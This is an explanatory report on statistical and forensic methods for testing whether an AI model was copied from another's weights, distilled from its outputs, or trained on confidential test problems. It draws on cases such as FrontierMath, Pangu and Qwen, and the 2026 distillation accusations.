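| Small test model, with 30–70% of its weights removed | 0.937 on average, 0.855 at worst |
| Small test model, distilled from the original | 0.002 |
| Small test model, trained independently | 0.003 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B) | 0.995 |
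| Code Llama 7B (Llama 2 7B with long further training on code) | 0.336 |
| Seven independent models with a similar design to Llama 2 7B | 0.0004 or less |

The test made no errors on these models, but the sample was small. It declares two models related if their score is higher than that of every unrelated model tried. With seven unrelated models, this rule cannot support a p-value below one in eight, however wide the gap in scores. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports perfect results for another weight comparison on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. Even if those 90 pairs were independent, a method with an actual false positive rate of 3% could still have produced no false positives. The exact version of Zhu and colleagues' test doesn't have this problem, because its p-value comes from the random order of the units rather than from a set of comparison models.

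Thakur and Khoury also measured how much performance is lost by deliberately hiding the relationship. In an experiment on very small networks, lowering the score to the threshold for unrelated models reduced performance by about 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by about 12%. If the first figure held for large models, some copiers would readily accept that loss.

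Other weight comparisons are designed to show in more detail how two models are related. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, studied more than 110 model pairs and could often distinguish models that shared a base but were later trained differently. The modelDNA tool can estimate the proportions in which several models were merged into one, and in one case its estimates were within 0.011 of the published values. It also gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear, which is valuable in a dispute because a forced yes or no could look much more certain than it is.

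### Using the order of the training data

Because B keeps its weights secret, A would probably have to begin with the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which needs only the probabilities that B's model assigns to text. Models tend to favour text from late in their training, because later steps gradually weaken the effect of earlier ones, and the test relies on this tendency. The researchers compare the effect to a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which traces of erased writing remain.

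A picks a sample of its training texts, which it shuffled before training, and ranks them by when its own model trained on them. It then ranks them again by the log-likelihood that B's model gives each one, meaning the logarithm of the probability. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. If n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's two ranks, the correlation is

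ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and will be close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other.

A can find the p-value by shuffling the training order on paper m times and recalculating the correlation each time:

p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high as the true order) / (m + 1)

The 1 on top counts the true order itself. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and a p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles. For Spearman's correlation there is a shortcut, because statisticians have worked out how it varies by chance. A can convert it to a t-statistic and look up the probability:

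t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

Suppose A tests 10,000 texts and finds a correlation of 0.06, which would be hard to see on a graph. Then t is 0.06 × √(9,998 / 0.9964), or about 6.0, and chance would produce a value that high about once in a billion tries. With only 1,000 texts, the same correlation would give a t of 1.9 and a p-value of about 0.03. The correlations in the real experiments were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test usually needs many texts.

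Many of the 40 or so fine-tuned models in those experiments came from Pythia, a family of public research models. The four Pythia derivatives with the weakest results were all among the smallest tested, and three of them had become far worse at predicting ordinary text than the models they came from. Fine-tuning had let these three escape detection by damaging them, which would make little sense for a company that copied weights to get a better product. To check for false positives, the researchers tested six models that had not trained on the Pythia data in either of the two orders used in the test, and all the p-values were above 0.1.

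The test also exposed a mistake in Pythia's documentation. A model supposedly trained on data without duplicates showed no correlation with the order of that data, but it matched the order of the version with duplicates with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Somebody had almost certainly mislabelled the file. A p-value that small rules out chance, but A could still test the wrong file or misread its own logs. Such errors are far more likely than one in 10⁶⁰, so B's lawyers would do better to look for them than to argue that the match is a coincidence.

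Long further training weakens the trace but may not remove it. For one version of OLMo, another family of public research models, the researchers could still detect the order of the data in the first training pass after 2.3 trillion more tokens of training, but they needed 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 0.0001.

Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds a lot of noise. A can reduce this noise by subtracting the log-likelihood that an unrelated reference model assigns to each text. The choice of reference matters a lot. In one Pythia experiment with 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3, and about 10⁻¹⁹ with a near-twin trained on almost the same data in a different order. A might have a suitable model left over from its own experiments, but training a large one for this purpose would be expensive.

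Many online services return only text. A can still test B's model by giving it the beginnings of training texts and checking whether the next token it produces matches the original. Using three million beginnings and one answer to each, Kuditipudi and colleagues still got a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. They estimated that a typical test would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for one of OpenAI's cheaper models. This is far less than the cost of a lawsuit, although B might notice millions of strange queries and block them.

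If A wanted outsiders to check the result, it would also have to show them its training texts and their order. The researchers suggest using a part of the data that the owner doesn't mind disclosing, such as the order in which Wikipedia articles appeared. But a dishonest owner could obtain the probabilities from B's model, then write a false training log to match them, which would produce a very small p-value. The test is therefore convincing only if A can prove that it fixed the order before it saw B's model, for example by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of the log with a third party when training ended.

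### Working from text alone

If A can't query the model, it may still have text that the model wrote. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two ways of using such text. One looks for short runs of words that appear in both the suspect text and A's training data, and checks whether the matches are mostly with data used late in training. This method needs a great deal of text. With 640,000 tokens from a Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3, which is too high to count as evidence. It fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens, or roughly a million words of English, and to about 0.0003 with 19.2 million.

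The other approach needs much less text but much more computing. A takes a saved copy of its model from shortly before the end of training and repeats the last stretch several times, using the same data in new random orders. If the suspect text came from A's model, the original model will tend to assign it a higher probability than the retrained copies do. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens (about a page) gave a median p-value of 0.0014. The results varied a lot, with about a quarter of the trials giving p-values above 0.06, partly because the researchers had only two retrained copies to compare. In experiments with tiny models, the test stopped working once the copier had fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original training run used. The test might therefore detect B selling access to A's model more or less unchanged, but it would probably miss a model that B had developed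 much further.

### Marks planted in advance

A can make detection easier by planting a mark in the model before anyone else receives it. One kind is a text watermark, for which A's software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, then slightly raises the chance of the favoured ones. A single sentence gives little evidence, but in a long text A can count the favoured words and calculate how likely the excess would be by chance. This helps if someone misuses the text, but it is less useful against B, which has the weights and could run them with software that doesn't add the watermark.

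A can build a trigger-response fingerprint into its model's weights by training the model to answer a strange prompt with a particular reply. It can later send the same prompt to the suspect model. If A picked the reply at random from a thousand equally plausible ones, an unrelated model would have about a one in a thousand chance of giving it. With three such triggers, the chance of an unrelated model giving all three replies would be about one in a billion. But once A reveals the prompts in a dispute, B can train the replies away in its next model, so A would want to keep a few other prompts secret.

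Studies disagree about how well these marks survive. In experiments in *DNF* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning completely erased one existing kind of fingerprint, while another, known as IF, still worked every time. *KinGuard* (2026) tested a version of IF on other data and found that it was unreliable after fine-tuning and that merging the marked model with another quickly erased it. KinGuard's own fingerprint did much better in the same tests, but a paper that introduces a new mark is not the most neutral source on how well it works. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of watermarks in image classifiers, which found that none reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning. A therefore has strong evidence if it finds its mark in B's model, but learns very little if the mark is missing.

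An owner can get some of the same benefit without altering the model. In *Membership is Ownership*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose that the developer of an image generator keep part of its training data secret and later check whether a suspect model reconstructs those images unusually well. They found that this method held up better than watermarks when someone fine-tuned the stolen model, but it depends on the choice of images staying secret.

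A mark that differs between recipients' copies can show whose copy leaked, which a lineage test can't do. In January 2024, a model called miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said on X that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked it. He described it as a watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later tested it against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and got a p-value too small to represent, which is consistent with his account. Two unrelated models of the same design gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

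A lineage test can show that a leaked file is Mistral's model, but it can't show whose copy leaked if every customer received identical weights. A different mark in each copy could identify the source. Mensch did not explain what the watermark was or whether it had helped Mistral trace the leak. Individual marks are probably worth adding if an owner wants to enforce a confidentiality obligation against one of many recipients, even if a skilled thief could remove them, because a careless employee is unlikely to try.

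### False accusations

Similar answers are not reliable evidence that one model was built from another's weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried a published test that compares the next words two models predict. Two Pythia models that EleutherAI had trained separately on nearly the same data scored 0.80 for similarity, while a model derived from one of them scored only 0.77 against its parent. The published test would have given the separately trained pair a p-value of about one in 100,000, wrongly indicating that one was copied from the other.

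The arithmetic was correct, but the test used the wrong comparison models. It compares the similarity between two models with scores from a set of unrelated models, which here ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Those unrelated models had trained on different data, so their scores showed how similar two models are when they share neither weights nor data. Commercial developers train on much of the same public text, so anyone who bases an accusation on similar answers could easily make the same mistake.

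A crude comparison of weights can also mislead. On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter language model. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub that accused Huawei of deriving it from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model by Alibaba. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, where only some parts of the model process each token.

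Their method measures how widely the weights are spread in each of a model's attention matrices, which control how the model relates the words in a passage to one another. This gives one number per matrix per layer, and plotting the numbers from the first layer to the last gives a curve. Pangu's curves had an average correlation of 0.927 with Qwen's. The researchers also examined some openly documented derivatives, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made from one of its own smaller models, and the derivatives' curves stayed close to the originals'.

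These checks suggest that the method can recognise a real derivative, but they don't measure how often it would wrongly flag an independently built model. Most pairs among the twelve models in the comparison had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, so models from different developers often have fairly similar curves. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below the figure for Pangu and Qwen. The method also reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per type of matrix, and it has no equivalent of the random unit order or the shuffled data. The paper called an accidental match extremely unlikely but had no sound way to calculate the probability. Its result did not prove copying, but it was a good reason to run a more discriminating test, which was possible because both companies had published their weights.

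Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). HonestAGI had also found a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied that it followed open-source licences and marked copyright clearly (zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). This answer is reasonable, because a company can reuse another's published software for running models and still train its own weights from scratch. Alibaba had not commented two days after the denial. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived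 copy remained available.

Neither side's public case settled the matter. HonestAGI's similarity score had no reliable error rate, and outsiders couldn't check Huawei's denial without the model's training records.

### What a match leaves open

Even if A runs a good test and gets a p-value of one in a billion, it may not know who copied from whom. The tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Thakur and Khoury give the same result whichever model came first. A shared ancestor is also enough for a match, so Mistral's leaked model would match every other derivative of the large Llama 2 model, including many made by people with no connection to Mistral.

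The training-order test is more informative here. A chose its random order during its own training, so a model that existed earlier can't contain a trace of it, and neither can a model whose only connection to A's is a shared ancestor. Even without copying weights, though, B could have produced the same correlation by obtaining A's data files and training on them in the same order. Training on A's outputs might conceivably leave a weak trace too, although the experiments with model queries used only models that had inherited weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to tell from log-likelihoods alone which of two models is the parent, which could help when A has no record of its training order.

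A match doesn't show who took the weights either. B's researchers might have taken them from B's own hosting servers, or downloaded a leaked copy without knowing where it came from. In a trade secret case, this difference could decide whether B is liable.

The date of the copying is also uncertain, though A can sometimes narrow it down. If A saved its model at regular intervals and B's model is clearly closest to the version from March, B probably obtained the weights in March or later. This gives A only an earliest date, because B could have kept the file for a year before using it.

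Whether the copying was a breach depends on what B had permission to do. Alibaba released Qwen-2.5 14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and distribute the result if they keep the required notices. Even if Huawei had built Pangu from it, the main complaint would have been that Huawei failed to credit Alibaba and misled the public by claiming to have trained Pangu from scratch. In the hosting example, B could have had permission to fine-tune A's weights for A's customers. A lineage test could show that B's own model descended from those weights, but A would still need to show from the contract that B had no right to make it.

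## Testing whether a model was trained on restricted text

B could misuse A's material without copying A's weights. A might lend B confidential test problems for a single evaluation, and B might train its own model on them. B might also collect and train on the answers that A's model gives to customers, although A's terms of service forbid using them to build a competing model. A lineage test would not detect either misuse, because B's weights would be its own, so A would have to look for signs that B's model was trained on the text. The test problems are secret, so B must neither reveal them nor train on them. Anyone with an account can get the answers, so for those A can rely only on the non-use obligation.

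### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, developed it for classifiers, which sort examples into categories. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between examples it was trained on and other examples. The method worked on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, including ones trained on hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive.

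For a language model, the usual measure is its loss on the text, which is low when the model finds each token easy to predict from the ones before it:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so the simplest test is to check whether the loss falls below some threshold. This works badly because every language model has a low loss on nursery rhymes and standard legal phrases. Better tests estimate how much more likely the observed loss would be if the model had trained on the text than if it had not. In a laboratory, researchers can do this by training many small models, some with the text and some without, and recording the losses of both groups.

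### The missing false-positive rate

A judge would want to know how often a membership inference test wrongly flags a model that was never trained on the restricted text. To measure that, the claimant would have to train the developer's model many times without the text, but the claimant doesn't know the developer's data or training recipe and could hardly afford the computing. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that the test is therefore unsound as evidence against a commercial developer.

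Researchers' most common substitute is to run the test on text written after B stopped collecting data, which B can't have trained on, and count the false alarms. But newer text mentions newer events, so it may be harder for a model to predict for reasons unrelated to membership. Comparing text from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem, but the result then applies only to text from around that date. B may also have collected some of its sources a year before the cut-off, so none of the supposed training texts from those sources would be in its data.

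Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flagged texts that merely resembled something in the training data. An accused company could discredit an auditor by demonstrating this in court. The problem would be serious for mathematics questions, since many new ones are variations on old ones.

An invented example shows how much depends on the error rate. Suppose that 5% of companies in B's position would train on A's test problems. A's test catches 60% of the companies that do and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. Among 1,000 such companies, 50 would be guilty and the test would flag 30 of them. It would also flag 9 or 10 of the 950 innocent ones. The probability that a flagged company is guilty is

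(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 76%

That is above the "more likely than not" standard of a US civil case, though about one accusation in four would be wrong. If the false positive rate were 5%, the probability would be 39%, and at 10% it would be 24%. A doesn't know which of these rates applies to B's model, so it can't tell from its result whether B is probably guilty.

A clean result would help B only a little. The test would miss 20 of the 50 guilty companies, so the probability that B is guilty would fall from 5% to about 2%.

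### Dataset inference

The signal from one text is weak, but A can combine the signals from many. In dataset inference, A compares the loss of B's model on the texts A shared with its loss on similar texts A held back. Suppose the average loss is 0.02 lower on the shared texts, while losses within each group typically vary by 0.3. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time with 1,000 texts in each group, but only about once in a million times with 10,000 in each.

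The calculation assumes that the two groups of texts differ only in whether B received them. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this holds in Maini and colleagues' version, which uses an author's unpublished drafts as the held-back texts. A finished article is usually better written than its drafts, so a model might predict the article more accurately even if it trained on neither.

Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, news stories and fan sites.

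This second objection matters much less for confidential text. If only a few engineers have seen a test problem, B's model is unlikely to have learned about it from other sources unless it leaked. A can deal with the first objection by writing all its problems before sharing any and then choosing at random which ones B receives. An owner of secret documents can therefore get better evidence than a newspaper can, but only if it prepares before handing them over.

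### Planted canaries

A can prepare more thoroughly by planting a canary, a piece of text included only so that it can be recognised later. A picks a string at random from a large set of equally likely ones, such as all nine-digit numbers, and puts it in the document. Once B's model is available, A measures the model's loss on the real string and on, say, 999 others from the same set, then ranks them all from lowest loss to highest.

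If B's model never trained on the document, the real string is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Its chance of ranking in the top k of N strings is therefore k/N, so a place in the top ten of 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues show that this holds however else B trained its model, because the randomness comes from A's choice of string, just as it came from the coin toss in the earlier test.

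A nine-digit number in the middle of a geometry problem looks odd, so B's software might delete it while cleaning the data. A could vary ordinary details instead, such as people's names or a triangle's side lengths. Each choice would leave a fainter trace, but A could combine the results from hundreds of them. As with marks in the weights, A could make different choices for each recipient, and it would learn little from finding no trace.

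Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark in the text, which is in effect a canary spread over many word choices. In their illustration, a passage contains 28 words favoured by a secret key where about nine would be expected, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion tries. They cite work that detected training on watermarked text even when it made up only 5% of the data. The other is getting the model to repeat a long, unpredictable passage, perhaps 50 tokens, from a short prompt. For a test problem, this passage would have to be the wording of the question, because the model could give a correct answer by solving the problem.

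### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished, so people assumed that no developer could train on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch publicly acknowledged for the first time that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

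After contributors and others complained, Epoch AI said in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising and for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. It could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so consistently.

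The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements, but The Decoder reported that these only required them to keep the problems secret. Most of them had believed that Epoch alone would use their work. OpenAI was the company best placed to exploit the problems, but its promise not to train on them was only verbal, according to Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the o3 score was genuine but said they couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to keep its word, because it could no longer use the test to measure how good its models were if they had memorised it.

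Epoch AI has since published comparisons of the kind Glazer described. The most detailed is in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which divides GPT-5.4 Pro's results by what OpenAI had access to. FrontierMath's hardest problems are in Tier 4.

| Problems | What OpenAI had | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, accessible (237) | Questions and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out (53) | Questions only | 42% |
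| Tier 4, accessible (28) | Questions and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out (20) | Neither | 55% |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. On Tiers 1–3, the model did better on problems where OpenAI had the solutions, as it would if OpenAI had trained on them, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about one time in five. On Tier 4, the model did much better on the problems OpenAI had never received. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for that gap, and cheating could not explain its direction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar earlier result, in which GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out set, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

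The comparison for Tiers 1–3 also tests less than it appears to, because OpenAI had all 290 questions and lacked only 53 of the solutions. A company in that position could pay mathematicians to solve those 53, and its model might then do equally well on both sets.

Mistakes in the benchmark might provide a sharper test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model trained on an old solution with a wrong answer would tend to repeat that answer, while a model that worked the problem out would more often reach the right one. Epoch could count how often each developer's models gave the old wrong answers, but it would have to allow for the fact that a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author without having seen the solution.

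### Why a small held-out set is weak evidence

Suppose B's model solves 40 of the 100 problems B has seen and 12 of 50 that A held back. That is 40% against 24%, which looks damning. To check whether luck could explain it, A can divide the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of problems, and p is the overall success rate, 52 out of 150 or 0.347. The gap is 0.16 and the standard error is 0.082, so z is 1.94. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. With ten times as many problems and the same success rates, z would be 6.1 and the p-value around one in a billion.

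A small set can also fail to reveal real cheating. With the numbers of problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the gap is at least about 15 percentage points. If a developer had gained 10 points by training on the solutions, the comparison would miss it roughly three times in four. Epoch's finding of no significant difference is therefore compatible with either no cheating or a modest amount.

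The p-value is also valid only if the problems were divided at random, because otherwise one set may be harder. Interpreting it requires knowing how many models Epoch has compared, since more comparisons make a low p-value more likely to occur by chance.

A larger held-out set would help, but hard problems are expensive to write and don't stay secret indefinitely. To test a model that runs only on OpenAI's servers, Epoch has to send the questions to those servers and then rely on OpenAI not to keep or use them.

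### Uses short of training

A developer can gain a lot from another party's secret test problems without training on them. It can train twenty versions of a model with different settings, run each on the problems, and keep the one that scores best. Because the chosen model was never trained on the text of the problems, membership inference and canaries would not detect this use.

Selection like this can also inflate the score. Suppose all twenty versions are equally good and would solve 40% of problems like these in the long run. On 100 problems, chance alone would typically move each score by about five points, so the best of the twenty would score around 49% if their scores varied independently. The inflation would usually be smaller because real versions of a model tend to fail on the same problems. A could notice it by testing the chosen version on a held-out set, where it would score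 about 40%. But if some versions really are better, B learns which ones, and its chosen model improves on both sets. Comparing the two scores would therefore miss the most valuable kind of misuse.

Critics of the FrontierMath arrangement raised this possibility at the time, because a verbal agreement not to train on the problems might not cover it. A written non-use clause would have to name each kind of use.

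| Use of the problems | Does their text enter training? | What the clause would have to name |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the questions or solutions | Yes | Every stage of training, including reinforcement learning |
| Training on problems modelled on them | Only in altered form | Paraphrases, translations and new problems derived from the originals |
| Choosing between versions of a model | No | Selection of models, settings and data mixtures by score |
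| Checking the software that grades a model's reasoning | No | Building or tuning any system that judges answers during training |
| Studying failures to decide which data to buy | No | Use of individual results in planning research or purchases |

It would be easier to permit B one use, such as scoring a finished model and reporting the total, and forbid everything else. The clause could also limit the number of runs, name who may see individual results and require B to log every run. It would still be hard to enforce against a researcher who got an idea from the results.

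### Distillation bans and the accusations of 2026

Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones without objection. Disputes arise when they distil a competitor's model. OpenAI's services agreement prohibits customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

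In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies got around this by using resellers that spread requests over many accounts.

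Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, request metadata, clues from the infrastructure behind the accounts and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. According to Just Security, OpenAI had made a similar complaint to a House of Representatives committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

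In April, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Chinese campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts (ASIS International). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, which it said had lasted from 22 April to 5 June (Uren 2026, Lawfare). By October, Anthropic had reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. In September, it reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

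On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to obtain its models' reasoning, which users don't normally see. OpenAI first noticed the activity at the start of July. It recorded 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had identified 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it said it had stopped the campaign. It linked a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether one group was behind all the activity. It also said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

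In July, Moonshot denied that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. In September, three US security agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) issued a warning naming six companies. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

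In October, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. IBTimes UK pointed out that the report was based on anonymous sources and that nobody had published logs, account records or training data to support it. The companies involved had not publicly confirmed it.

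### From server logs to training data

The main evidence in these accusations comes from server logs, which record each account's prompts, the model's outputs and the time of each request. Logs are good evidence that somebody collected a large number of outputs. Combined with internet addresses and request metadata, they can also be good evidence of who collected them, though this is harder to establish when a reseller mixes many customers' traffic. The accuser has not published the logs, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them.

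Logs don't record what happened to an answer after it left the server. The recipient might have trained on it, used it to compare its own model with Claude, passed it on to a customer, or thrown it away. If Moonshot's 300,000 relayed requests came from customers, as Anthropic reported, the answers may have gone back to those customers, which could still breach Anthropic's terms. Moonshot could also have kept the answers for training, but the requests alone wouldn't show that it did.

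The MiniMax case is stronger than most because Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and matched the timing to MiniMax's public product plans. A company that sends 13 million requests concentrated on coding and tool use, then releases a model that is good at both, has probably trained on the answers. This is still an inference from the company's behaviour. Direct evidence would have to come from the model or MiniMax's own records.

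### Traces of a teacher model

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model trained on them the "student". The teacher's owner is best placed to detect this training if it watermarked the answers, because a student trained on them picks up a weak version of the watermark. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has watermarked text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026. The watermarking began too late to help with the accusations of February or June.

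Chang and colleagues at Meta developed a more sensitive way to find such a watermark using only the student's answers. They give the answers to a small unrelated model, called a probe, and calculate how its weights would need to change to make those answers more likely. They do the same with the teacher's answers, watermarked once with the real secret key and once with each of many decoy keys. They then subtract the changes that any competent answer to the same questions would produce. If the student trained on watermarked text, its remaining changes should resemble those for the real key more closely than those for the decoys. Ranking the keys by this resemblance gives a p-value in the same way as ranking a canary does, so a p-value of 0.001 requires 999 decoys.

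The researchers tested 1,200 student models trained on watermarked mathematical reasoning, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When the watermark at each word depended on one preceding token, the method detected 79% of the student models, compared with 29% for the best earlier method. When it depended on three, the method detected 45%, compared with 1.3%. In the earlier example with a 5% prior, a company flagged by a test with 45% detection and 0.1% false positives would be about 96% likely to be guilty. Compressing the student models or training them further by reinforcement learning did not remove the signal, but further training on ordinary text could weaken it in their answers. The largest student model had 8.2 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model has.

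The test limits the risk that a positive result is a coincidence, but it doesn't show how the watermarked text reached the student model. Claude's users post its answers on websites and in public code, and a developer that collects web pages will pick up some of them. The test might not detect a small amount, but as the share of AI-written text on the web grows, an accused company's claim that it collected the text by accident will become more plausible.

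*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a related approach that adjusts the teacher model's word choices using a stand-in student model, so that the mark is more likely to survive in a real student whose design the owner doesn't know.

Without a watermark, the owner has to rely on patterns that occur naturally in the teacher's text. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that testing the student alone was unreliable, because some teachers write text that every model predicts easily. Its test therefore measures how much more probable each candidate teacher's answers are under the student than under an earlier model from the same family. The test identifies a candidate as the teacher if its increase exceeds the runner-up's by a large enough margin on two separate sets of questions. The test requires the probabilities that the student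 assigns to text, which the student's developer may not provide.

The researchers tried this on seven public models whose developers had openly trained them on output from DeepSeek-R1. The test correctly identified the teacher in six cases. In the seventh, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on both sets of questions, but its lead on one set was well below the threshold, so the test did not identify a teacher. When the researchers removed DeepSeek-R1 from the list of candidates, the test did not wrongly identify any of the others. Seven trials without a false positive is encouraging, but a test with a 35% false positive rate would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

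The test was less reliable on 19 students that the researchers trained themselves, of which it detected 13. When they set its threshold without any examples from the real teacher and then removed that teacher from the candidates, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of the 19 cases. With similar error rates, if a company had a 5% chance of being guilty before the test, a positive result would raise that chance to only about 12%.

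The method also failed without the teacher's reasoning. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the share of tests that identified it as the teacher fell from 100% to zero. This is a serious obstacle for outsiders because leading commercial models don't show their full reasoning. It is a smaller obstacle for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have their own models' hidden reasoning and could use it in a test.

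The same researchers found that students of OpenAI's o1 inherited its habit of using unusual typographic characters. But three Google models that they did not expect to be students of o1 also showed smaller, statistically significant effects. One author works at OpenAI, which has an interest in such tests. The paper presents its findings about disputed models as preliminary.

Other tests need different kinds of access. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the student's weights but needs neither the teacher's weights nor the training data. One version picks the most likely teacher from a list. This is a risky basis for an accusation because some candidate will always be the most likely, even if none of them was the teacher. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) trains two groups of comparison models, some on the teacher's reasoning and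 some independently, and tests which group the suspect model resembles. The two groups separated completely in its experiments. To use the resulting false positive rate in court, the owner would have to show that its comparison models resembled what the accused company would have built without copying. Zhang and colleagues identified the same difficulty for membership inference.

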